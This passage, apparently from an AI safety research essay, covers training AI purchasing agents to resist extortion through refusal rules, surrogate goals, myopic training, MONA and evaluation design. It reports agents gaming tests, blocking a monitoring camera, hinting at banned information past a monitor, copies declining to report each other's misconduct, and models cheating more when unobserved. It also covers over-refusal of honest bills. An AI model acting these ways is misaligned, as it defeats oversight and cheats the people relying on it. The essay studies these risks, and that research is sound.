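But other extortionists can learn from the exception how large a threat to make. Tobias Baumann's essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* notes that an extortionist may want to make the biggest possible threat to force the target to give in. If a quarter of the calculating extortionists in the model could credibly threaten more than 100 points, they would do so in 20% of all episodes, and giving in to them would lose the agent 2 points per episode. The exception would still be worthwhile, but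 not if more than about 61% of calculating extortionists could make such threats. Keeping the threshold secret offers little protection when extortionists can test the agent.

The agent could refer serious threats to a person instead of paying. This helps if the person can call the police or find out whether the threat is real. But an extortionist who expects the person to pay has the same reason to threaten as before.

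Barrington's theory includes a different qualification for cases where the agent isn't sure an action would break the rule. The agent multiplies the seriousness of the possible violation by its probability, then rounds the result. Suppose that paying an extortionist $1,000 counts as one unit and the agent rounds to the nearest whole unit. A $1,000 invoice with a 2% chance of being extortion counts as 0.02, which rounds to zero, so the agent can pay it. A $100,000 invoice with the same 2% chance counts as 2, so the agent withholds the payment.

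An extortionist could try to get around this by splitting $100,000 into 100 invoices. Barrington suggests making the rounding stricter when the agent has already taken related risks, which here would mean adding up payments to the same recipient.

### Paying just rarely enough

In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin proposes giving in sometimes, but not often enough for threats to be profitable. The idea comes from a strategy for the ultimatum game that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a work of fiction. Suppose two players have $10 to split and the responder considers $5 fair. If the proposer offers $4, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would earn, but the responder still usually gets $4.

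Samin applies the same reasoning to Chicken. In his version, a driver who commits to going straight gets 5 points if the other swerves and loses 100 in a crash, while a fair arrangement would give each driver 2. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 1.85 points, which is less than the fair arrangement would give.

The permitted probability is so high because a crash would be a disaster for the driver making the threat. The stranger who threatens the purchasing agent would lose much less by attacking, so the agent must pay less than a third of the time. Suppose it pays 30% of the time. If every calculating extortionist has the same break-even point as the stranger, the agent loses an average of 1.35 points per episode, compared with 1.5 for a firm refuser, because it sometimes pays the committed extortionists. But if the calculating extortionists' break-even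 points vary as in the original model, the agent receives threats in 34% of episodes and loses about 4.6 points per episode.

The approach therefore depends on knowing what attacks cost the extortionist. Samin advises refusing outright if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs. With partial knowledge, he would pay only with a probability low enough to ensure that threats aren't worthwhile. For an extortionist with costs as low as CL0P's, that probability is close to zero.

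If the agent decides anew after each message, with a 30% chance of paying, an extortionist who sends the same demand three times has about a 66% chance of getting paid. The agent should therefore choose once per incident and stick to the result. Commenters on Samin's proposal raise the same problem for bargaining, where it is harder to solve because a supplier may have a good reason to come back with a better offer.

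Training also has to produce the right probability of paying. A judge who penalises every payment will push that probability towards zero. A developer could instead fine-tune the model on examples in which it pays three times in ten, or let a separate program make the random choice.

### Redirecting threats to something harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that gives extortionists something harmless to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the term in 2017. In Baumann's example, Alice comes to care strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead, so nobody dies if she refuses and he carries out the threat.

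The extortionist must believe that Alice really cares about the sphere, and threatening her with it should take about as much effort and as many resources as threatening her life. Caring about the sphere also mustn't distort her other decisions. Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes can make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

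Surrogate goals reduce the harm from threats but don't stop the payments. Suppose an agent in the threat model pays half the time and every extortionist switches to the harmless threat. The agent still receives threats in half its episodes, but its loss falls from 6.25 to 2.5 points per episode. An agent that always pays still loses 9.

A badly chosen surrogate can also attract threats. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that the target's bargaining position worsens if an extortionist loses less by threatening the surrogate than by threatening the original goal. For example, if the calculating extortionist lost 2 points instead of 5 by carrying out the harmless threat, his break-even point would fall from one-third to one-sixth, and he would now gain by threatening an agent that pays 30% of the time.

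A developer could combine a surrogate goal with a refusal policy, but the people who still threaten a known refuser are mostly those who ignore its record, and they may ignore its surrogate goal too. The order may also matter. Baumann warns that a commitment never to give in might provoke extortionists to punish the target, and suggests adopting the surrogate goal first so that the punishment falls on that goal instead. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk likewise write in their 2026 research agenda that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. Otherwise the agent may have set its demands before it had anything to lose from threats against the surrogate goal.

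### Prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding compared

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models, using the goal of preventing an extortionist from burning his own money. Each of their 101 scenarios had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. They wanted the model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They estimated these rates from 20 responses per scenario.

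They compared three main approaches. The first was a long prompt explaining the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on examples, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. The third was a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times. One call checks whether the message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second call rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and a third responds to the rewritten message without seeing the original.

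To look for side effects, the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Approximate change in the non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much worse than the other two | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
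| Three-step scaffold | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The fine-tuned models also received the surrogate-goal prompt in the non-threat test, so fine-tuning may not have caused the whole 9% change. Fine-tuning and the scaffold left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The prompt changed responses to ordinary threats and lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on those tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same.

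The researchers favour the scaffold because it had the fewest side effects. But it worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite many of the threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. The models are also old (the fine-tuning dates from April 2024), and newer ones may follow a long prompt more accurately.

The study measured how closely models could copy a chosen response, not whether they could learn to refuse, and its test prompt told them always to give in to highly effective threats. But a developer could adapt the scaffold so that one model call identifies extortion and a fixed program sends the refusal. Clever wording could then no longer persuade the agent to give in, although it might still prevent the model call from recognising the threat.

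### When extortionists attack anyway

A refusal rule doesn't stop people who ignore the agent's policy or who attack to protect their own reputations. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that carrying out a threat usually sends a signal that hurts the extortionist, but that members of the mafia, for example, might gain respect from it.

In the comments on Samin's proposal, a reader asks whether an agent that refuses threats would also refuse to swerve for a boulder rolling towards its car. Samin replies that it should swerve for a natural boulder, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to roll, but not for one that somebody set rolling because they expected it to swerve. An attacker who doesn't care how targets respond is like the natural boulder, and paying him might be sensible. But an agent that pays people who seem unable to adapt gives every extortionist a reason to seem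 that way, for example by sending an employee or a program with no authority to negotiate.

If this objection applies, the number of threats will stay level long after the agent's refusals are widely known, and attacks will keep following refused threats. The developer can then compare the share of threats that refusal prevents with the condition for refusal given earlier. Better defences against attacks may help more than changing the rule.

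### When the rule catches ordinary business

A careless rule may also lead the agent to refuse warnings and hard bargaining. Another commenter gives the example of a bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. The bank would want to repossess the house anyway, so this is a warning, and ignoring it would be disastrous. Baumann thinks teaching machines to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem.

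Training data can include ordinary bargaining labelled as threats. In the test prompt that Oesterheld and colleagues used, the examples of effective threats include an employee who wants a reasonable raise and will otherwise join a competitor, and a business rival who wants a 15% discount and will otherwise open a competing store. If a developer labelled such messages as extortion and rewarded refusal, the agent would learn to turn down ordinary requests.

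Even a good detector makes many mistakes when threats are rare. Suppose the purchasing agent receives 10,000 messages, and 100 of them are threats. A detector that catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of other messages would flag 95 threats and 99 ordinary messages. More than half of the agent's refusals would then go to honest suppliers and customers.

Unpaid bills and lost suppliers are signs of this problem, but the agent's total reward may not reveal it if refusals also save money. The developer can have people read a sample of the refused messages and count how many came from someone who would have gained by doing what they said they would do.

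### When later training wears the rule away

Barrington considers the worry that an advanced AI system would learn to abandon its absolute rules. He replies that it would have no incentive to, because the reward penalizes violations however much they achieve. This is true only while the penalty remains part of the reward. If the developer later trains the purchasing agent on company profits, with threats among the episodes, paying will again score better than refusing.

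Experiments with other rules suggest that earlier training gives only partial protection. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to follow a set of principles, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The earlier training slowed the models in learning to answer these requests but didn't prevent it. The slowdown was about as large when the principles left out the rule against causing harm, so that rule doesn't seem to have provided the protection.

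*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that training a model with rewards for task success alone reduced the share of attempts in which it completed tasks safely under restricted permissions from 72.9% to 25.0%. Training that also subtracted a penalty for violations instead raised the share from 72.9% to 91.7%, and the model did more useful work than before training. A developer can therefore protect a refusal rule by continuing to penalize payment in all later training that includes threats.

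Models keep learned rules better when later training ignores the rules than when it rewards breaking them. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares GRPO training that rewarded both safety and usefulness with GRPO training on 5,000 general prompts and no reward for safety. Leaving out the safety reward lowered Qwen3-4B's final safety score by 13.2 points, but by only 1.4 points for a version that had learned safety at an earlier stage. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that later training for helpfulness changed safety much less than the original safety training had. These results support leaving threats out of later training if the developer can't score them properly.

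An agent that almost never tries paying may also keep refusing because training has few payments to reinforce. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models on puzzles where they had to learn when to switch away from a familiar choice. When successful switches were rare, some training runs taught the model to switch for every rule and others taught it nothing. If refusal survives one training run, that is therefore weak evidence that it will survive the next.

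How an agent words its refusals may affect how long it keeps refusing as training continues. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that adding safety examples doesn't reliably preserve safe behaviour through further fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to refusals that are unlike the model's usual language, and recommend replies that sound natural for the model and address the request. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly got better results from fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses than on those of the stronger GPT-4. An agent trained to refuse in its own words and discuss the threatened outage will probably keep refusing for longer than one trained on a stock sentence.

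To measure erosion, a developer can adapt the persistence score from the helpfulness study. It needs the refusal rates of three versions of the model: $R_1$ after refusal training only, $R_2$ after the later training only, and $R_{12}$ after both in that order. The share of the refusal training that survives is

$$\frac{R_{12} - R_2}{R_1 - R_2}.$$

If the three rates are 98%, 40% and 80%, about 69% of the effect has survived. The score doesn't show how quickly the rest disappeared. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment that would count the exposures to later training needed to reverse a learned rule and measure the time until the first violation. The experiment would also raise the stakes beyond those in training, so the purchasing agent would face a threat worse than a $10,000 outage.

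Barrington's vetoer offers a different kind of protection, because the developer can leave it out of later training. The maximizer would then gain by finding payments that the vetoer doesn't recognise, such as a "consulting fee" for the extortionist. New recipients in the accounts shortly after a threat would suggest that the maximizer had found such a payment.

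## Keeping the safety benefits of short-horizon training

Scoring the purchasing agent over whole trials, or scoring its copies as a group, teaches it to accept a loss now so that later episodes or other copies do better. Some AI safety researchers would rather agents didn't learn this, so they favour myopic training, which aims to leave an agent with no incentive to influence anything beyond the current step or episode. Per-episode reward is a simple form of myopic training, so these researchers want to keep the same feature that teaches an agent to give in to threats.

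### Why short-sighted agents may be safer

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses a system that recommends news articles and earns reward for predicting what people will click. It could raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. If the learning algorithm ignores the system's effect on its future audience, the system has no incentive to drive readers away. The developer therefore doesn't have to anticipate and penalise every kind of manipulation.

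An agent that cares only about the current episode also has little reason to influence its own future training, do favours for its copies or seek lasting power. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), people could often give such an agent what it wants without giving up much, and one copy would readily report another's misconduct if that earned it reward.

Suppose the developer uses a second copy of the purchasing agent to check the first copy's payments. When the checking copy reports an improper payment, it earns 1 point and the purchasing copy loses 5. The checker gains by reporting if the developer scores the copies separately, but if both receive the group's total, each report lowers that total by 4 points, so the checker learns not to report. A developer who uses group reward to teach refusal would therefore need to exclude the checks from that reward.

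But short-sightedness also creates a safety risk. Redwood Research warns that outsiders can easily sway an agent that wants only a small, immediate reward. An extortionist could demand that the purchasing agent switch off a security check rather than send money, and an agent concerned only with today's losses might comply. Teaching the agent to refuse threats is therefore partly a safety measure.

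### A test for hidden foresight

Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether an agent that is supposed to be short-sighted really is. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one extra point in the next round.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

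An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But whatever the agent did in the previous round, defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current one. A short-sighted learner should therefore defect, which counts as passing the test.

Refusing a threat is like cooperating in this game. In the earlier trial example, an agent that refuses once and otherwise gives in loses 5 points now but avoids losing 8 later. A developer who relies on foresight to make the agent refuse therefore wants it to fail this kind of test when the choice concerns a threat, and to pass it everywhere else.

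An ordinary policy-gradient learner that gave future rewards no weight almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cooperate "hidden" here, because it exists but the learner doesn't act on it. They then added an outer loop, a second selection process on top of ordinary training. This was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best-performing fifth. The game's rewards stayed the same, but agents now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

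The researchers offer two explanations. First, selection can cover a longer period than a learner's own updates, so it favours learners whose earlier cooperation is now raising their scores. Second, selection can respond to a correlation between cooperating now and scoring well. An agent that cooperates now tends to score better because it probably cooperated last round too. This correlation would explain why cooperation appeared even when replacement followed every round.

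Correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. In another experiment, 10 of 30 agents trained with Q-learning, a value-based method, kept cooperating most of the time even though the method ignored future rewards. This happened only with specially chosen starting conditions. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this result, because it covers learners that almost stop experimenting, and these agents kept choosing at random one time in ten.

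A developer could create an outer loop unintentionally by choosing which version of a product to keep. Suppose several versions of the purchasing agent are in use, extortionists can tell them apart, and the developer keeps whichever lost least on its most recent day. In the trial example, a version that starts refusing loses 13.5 points on the first day, while a version that pays loses 9. On the second day, the refusing version loses only 7.5. A developer who chose on the second day or later would therefore keep the refusing version, even if each training update had counted only a single day's results. But choosing this way could also favour a version that had made its later work easier by driving away difficult suppliers.

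To prevent such effects, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners among copies of the environment so that a different learner gets the benefit of each sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping generally brought cooperation close to its original level, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement after every round. Swapping didn't help in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made recommenders change their readers' interests more than ordinary training did. It would also remove the reward for refusing threats, so a developer who wants an outer loop to teach refusal would have to leave agents in place during episodes with threats.

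### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Training can encourage an agent to look further ahead than the period its developer calls an episode. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two meanings of the word. The "intuitive episode" is a natural unit chosen by the developer, such as a game of chess or a day of purchasing. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If the developer scores the purchasing agent over ten-day trials, the incentivized episode lasts ten days, even if the developer still calls each day an episode.

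A model's goals can also extend beyond the end of the episode. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes and ending up with one that wants to maximize gold coins over all time. Training doesn't directly reward this longer-term goal, but it may not remove it if the model collects just as many coins in the ten minutes. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make such goals at least somewhat more likely, because they give the model more practice reasoning about distant consequences, but he is unsure how strong this effect is. Even a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the following year.

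OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might care only about reward in the current episode, or about reward for every copy that shares its weights. The second motive is probably more dangerous, because it gives the copies a common goal.

A 2026 analysis of these motives argues that training selects for the narrower one when episodes affect each other. Suppose a model must report honestly in one episode on what a copy did in another. If the model cares about its copy's future reward, it may report less honestly and score lower. A model with the same motive working on a shared codebase may help with a copy's task and finish less of its own. This pressure is weak or absent when episodes are isolated. The wider motive might also develop first, because texts that models learn from often treat all copies of an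 AI system as one individual with one name.

The analysis tentatively gives a 55% chance that near-future reward seekers will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they will have wider goals and act strategically to preserve them, and a 20% chance that they will have wider goals without acting strategically to preserve them. These figures are informed guesses that depend partly on how much training episodes will interact and how easily a model's idea of itself can change.

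The argument applies to threats because they make episodes interact. Per-episode reward weakens an agent's tendency to refuse threats for the sake of later episodes, while scoring over a long enough trial strengthens it. Scoring by trial therefore removes one of the pressures that would otherwise keep the agent concerned only with the current episode.

### Short-sighted agents that still cooperate

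Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might cooperate with its copies. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Hubinger and Xu imagine a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes away 10 points in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. But suppose the agent reasons that its earlier versions think exactly as it does. If it presses the button, they probably pressed it too, and it has already lost 10 points. If it doesn't press, they probably didn't either. Not pressing then looks 9 points better.

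An agent that followed functional decision theory (FDT) and cared only about today's losses could likewise refuse an extortionist who had predicted its policy. An equally short-sighted agent that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would press the button and pay the extortionist.

Hubinger and Xu suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always defect against its copies and always take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This might keep a short-sighted agent from cooperating across episodes, but an agent that reasoned this way about threats would give in whenever it expected the threatened harm to be worse than meeting the demand. Causal decision theory meets several of their requirements, but not the requirement that the agent never turn itself into a different kind of agent, because an agent that follows it can gain by doing so.

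One commenter on the essay thinks current policy-gradient training already pushes reward-seeking models towards defecting in such situations, as it did in the Kimi experiment. That would limit cooperation between copies but also make the models worse at resisting threats. A model might conceivably learn to reason one way about extortionists and another about its copies, but it is unclear whether training can reliably produce that combination.

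### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

The agent can stay short-sighted if somebody else looks ahead for it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose scoring each step by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". With $r^I$ for the immediate reward and $r^A$ for the approval, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

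$$r^I + r^A.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards the agent receives at later steps. MONA leaves them out, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a later success that the overseer didn't foresee.

In the threat model, an agent loses 10 points immediately if it pays, but loses nothing for refusing until the attack comes. An agent scored only on immediate losses would refuse, but it would also refuse to pay for parts that arrive next week. Suppose the overseer subtracts 8 points for paying, because it will attract more threats, and 15 for refusing, because of the expected attack. Paying then scores −18 and refusing −15, the same totals as with the earlier penalty for future threats.

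Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same feedback. Language models did the first two tasks, and a simple agent did the third on a small grid.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests that poor programs could pass | Programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
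| Summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hinted at nationality despite a monitor | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | The agent blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | The agent pushed in one block |

On the programming task, ordinary training earned more measured reward but produced worse programs. The language-model tasks had only two steps per episode, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours or days. In the grid task, fairly inaccurate approval could still produce good behaviour, though the researchers sometimes had to let the agent look a few steps ahead.

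The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based their approval of each summary on the decision a frozen model then made, and the agent again learned to hint at nationality. For threats, the overseer should therefore set the 8-point deduction in advance, from judgement or from data about other agents. If the deduction instead depended on how many threats followed each reply, the agent would gain from anything that lowered the count, including tactics the overseer wouldn't approve of.

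MONA also has a drawback, since the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. This drawback matters less for threats, because the developer already knows the strategy the agent should learn. But MONA doesn't prevent misbehaviour that takes only one step, such as persuading the overseer that a payment is harmless.

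In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that advice may be out of date.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that MONA could produce agents that care about a single action instead of a whole episode, which would leave them very little room to seize power. The essay also proposes setting the approval to zero when the agent is in use, so that every action serves the reward for the whole task. That would be a mistake for an agent that faces threats, because it would also remove the approval's deduction for future threats, and the agent would go back to giving in.

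The developer also has to decide what the overseer should approve of. Carlsmith points out that rewarding a model for actions that seem likely to increase a company's long-term profit may teach it to care about long-term profit, or about some other long-term goal that looks the same to the overseer. Penalizing only payments to extortionists carries less of this risk than rewarding anything that seems good for the company's reputation.

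### Confining foresight to threats

If nobody can estimate how a payment affects later threats, the developer may have to let the agent learn from later episodes. But the developer can limit this to replies to recognised threats, and count only the losses from later threats. A refusal would then get credit for the threats it prevents. Decisions about orders and prices would still get credit only for the current episode, so the agent would get no credit for pressuring a supplier today to win a discount next week.

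This restriction depends on recognising threats. With the detector from the earlier example, more than half of the long-horizon updates would concern ordinary business and would mostly add noise, because the agent's replies to honest suppliers have little effect on how often extortionists threaten it.

A more serious worry is that foresight learned from threats could spread to other work, just as training the Kimi model on one simple game changed its answers to general questions about decision theory. To check for this, the developer could test the purchasing agent on threat-free versions of Krueger and colleagues' game before and after training. If the agent is more likely after training to give up points now for more later, the foresight has probably spread. Sending recognised threats to a separate model would contain the foresight better, but the developer would have to train and run two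 models.

The developer can also limit how far ahead the agent looks. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and relies on approval for everything later. In the grid task, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but made the agent more likely to discover the trick with the camera. In the trial example, six episodes are enough to teach refusal, so trials of 20 episodes would make the agent look further ahead than it needs to.

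### Whether refusing needs a long-term goal

A fixed habit of refusing needs no foresight, because the developer can penalise each payment to an extortionist in the episode where it happens. Hubinger and Xu note that an agent could have the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button in their example. This is a problem for them, because short-sightedness then doesn't guarantee the behaviour they want, but it helps someone teaching an agent to refuse threats.

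On this view, the conflict comes from particular training methods and has little to do with refusal itself. That seems right when the developer can recognise threats and roughly predict how extortionists will respond. In that case, penalising payments directly is probably the best choice, because it keeps the agent's horizon short and avoids the noise of long trials.

But a reward-seeking model might refuse only because it expects a grader to penalise payment. Redwood Research notes that it is unclear how such a model would behave in deployment if there were no reward to seek. It might act as if it were still in training, or it might act on other motives. A model with a settled habit of refusing wouldn't depend on a grader, but the two models could behave identically during training.

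A fixed habit also doesn't adjust when circumstances change. If extortionists stop checking the agent's record, refusal may become the worse policy, and the developer has to notice this and change the penalty. A far-sighted agent might adjust by itself, but for a developer worried about long-term goals, keeping the agent short-sighted is worth the work of reviewing the policy every few months.

The conflict is hardest to avoid with implicit extortion, where the manipulator never announces a threat. The developer can't penalise payments that nobody recognises as extortion. To keep the agent short-sighted, people have to search its records for signs that compliance is attracting further demands, and the company will probably suffer some losses before they find any.

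## Testing whether an agent resists threats

After training, the developer needs to know how often the purchasing agent pays when somebody threatens it. Its average reward won't show this, because an agent that seldom receives threats can score well whether or not it gives in to them. The developer has to send the agent threats and count how often it pays.

### The same threat in two settings

In every run, a stranger demands $1,000 and threatens to cause the $10,000 outage. In half of the runs, he is a one-off extortionist. He picked the company at random, knows nothing about the model and won't come back, and nobody else will learn how the agent answered. In the other half, he records each answer, and he and other extortionists use the records to choose their next targets. The demand, the harm and his chance of following through are the same in both halves.

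Refusing can prevent later threats only in the recorded setting, so the difference between the two payment probabilities shows how much the agent's refusal depends on being recorded.

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told small open-weight models either that their choice was anonymous or that future opponents would see it. Making the choice public raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 4 points among ordinary chat models.

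An agent might also react to the word "record" without considering what the record is for. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Some models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses. The developer can check for this with a third setting, in which the stranger keeps records for his accounts but never uses them to choose targets. An agent that understands the situation should act as it does in the unrecorded setting.

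Each run should last several messages. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had models try to extract money from one another in conversation. Asking for a little at a time worked better than making a single request, and targets that asked for verification defended themselves better than targets that flatly refused. The developer should therefore record requests for verification separately from refusals. The developer should also count a payment only when money leaves the simulated account.

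### Controls

The two settings can't distinguish an agent that resists extortion from one that never pays anybody, so the developer also needs to test the agent with messages that call for different responses.

| Control | Example | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | The stranger asks for $1,000 and threatens nothing | Decline |
| Honest warning | A supplier will stop deliveries until the manufacturer pays an overdue bill | Pay |
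| Ordinary offer | A supplier raises its price and will otherwise sell to someone else | Accept if the parts are still worth it |
| Empty threat | The stranger threatens to repaint his own fence | Decline |
| Grave harm | A kidnapper is holding an employee | Alert a person at once |

The plain request shows how often the agent pays without a threat. The request should continue for as many messages as the threats do. Otherwise, the agent might pay more often after threats only because it was asked more times.

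Empty threats, meaning threats to do something the target wouldn't mind, are a useful control because some models in the surrogate-goal experiments gave in to them as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that models have seen few truly pointless threats in their training data. When someone in a text threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, there is usually reason to think the other person would mind.

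The developer has to decide before the test whether the agent should give in to threats of grave harm. If the policy allows the agent to give in above some threshold of harm, the test should include threats just below and just above that threshold. An agent that gives in well below it would let extortionists succeed with lesser threats.

### How many runs to make

Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the payment probabilities in the two settings. The number of runs needed in each is roughly

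$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The factor of 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To tell 10% from 15%, the developer needs 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per setting. Telling 10% from 30% takes only about 60 runs per setting, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

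Small tests can easily miss a moderate effect. *Inter-Agent Influence*, the study of coercion between language-model agents, used 100 runs per condition for most combinations of models and scenarios, which gave it 80% power to detect only effects of about 13 to 25 percentage points or more.

A developer worried about extortionists with very low costs needs to show that its agent rarely pays in absolute terms. In the earlier CL0P example, the gang covered the cost of its software flaw if more than 0.75% of victims paid. If an agent makes no payments in 400 independent runs, the developer can be 95% confident that it pays less than 0.75% of the time. Twenty runs without a payment would rule out only payment rates above about 14%.

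Repeated runs of the same message give less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose the developer sends each of 10 threats 68 times, and replies to the same threat have a correlation of 0.05. For estimating the overall payment probability, those 680 runs give only about as much information as 156 independent ones. In an extreme case, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the same 570 questions ten times with randomness set to zero, and its accuracy never changed. The developer should write many different threats, use each one in both settings, and keep the randomness at the level customers will use.

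### Letting the extortionists adapt

The single-threat test measures the probability that the agent pays, but it doesn't show whether refusing keeps threats away. To test that, the developer runs the agent through a series of episodes with simulated extortionists who at first expect payment and revise their expectations after each episode. The developer records the threat rate and the total loss.

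Two simple programs serve as baselines, one that always pays and one that always refuses. Suppose the threat rate starts at 90% and moves halfway towards its new level after each episode, as in the earlier trial example. On average, over 20 episodes, the program that always pays receives 18 threats and loses 180 points, while the one that always refuses receives 3.6 threats and loses 54 points. An agent that pays half the time would receive 10.8 threats and lose 135 points.

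The agent shouldn't always know that the extortionists keep records. An agent that refuses when told about a record and otherwise always pays would lose 54 points if every extortionist announced one, but 180 if they all kept records secretly.

The developer can keep the agent from knowing which episode is the last by borrowing wording from *CoopEval* (2026), which tells a model that the players it meets later will see its action and that there is an 80% chance of another round. For threats, 80% may be too low. If each further episode has an 80% chance of happening, an agent that usually gives in loses 5 points by refusing once and saves about 5.3 points by preventing later threats. Giving in and refusing are then almost equally good, so the test would reveal little. At 95%, refusing saves about 7.2 points.

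The threat rate may also stop falling for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) studies the chain-store game when rivals also receive outside information about the chain. This information weakens the chain's incentive to build a reputation, so some rivals may keep entering even if the game is very long and the chain is very patient. If the simulated extortionists have other sources of information, such as leaked instructions, the developer shouldn't expect threats to disappear and should judge the agent by comparing it with the program that always refuses, when both face the same extortionists.

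### Reading the results

The payment rates in this table are invented, but each row shows a pattern that a developer might find.

| Unrecorded threat | Recorded threat | Empty threat | Honest warning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 95% | The agent gives in when the harm is real |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% | It pays anyone who applies pressure |
| 2% | 2% | 1% | 95% | It refuses threats and still pays its bills |
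| 2% | 2% | 1% | 4% | It refuses everything |
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 95% | It refuses mainly when extortionists keep records |

An agent that refuses every demand will do well on tests with extortion threats but badly on tests with honest warnings. More training against extortion would probably make it even less willing to pay its bills, so the developer should add examples of legitimate demands to the training data.

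An agent that refuses mainly when recorded may be reasoning well by the standards of causal decision theory (CDT). But if the agent gives in to extortionists who claim to act alone, they will all claim it, and the agent usually can't check whether it's true. A developer who has decided that refusing is the better policy should therefore want the agent to refuse whether or not it is recorded.

It would be more surprising if the agent paid more often when its choices were recorded. The agent may have taken the record as a sign that it faced a professional criminal who was sure to carry out the threat. The developer can test that explanation by explicitly stating the chance of an attack.

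### When the developer is watching

An agent may also behave differently when it thinks its developer is watching. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. In half of the runs, they told the model that a human auditor would review every change. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without this notice and 75% with it. Kimi K3 cheated in 95% of runs without it and 43% with it (60 runs each). DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed. These comparisons were exploratory, and the effect across the five models in the main study wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

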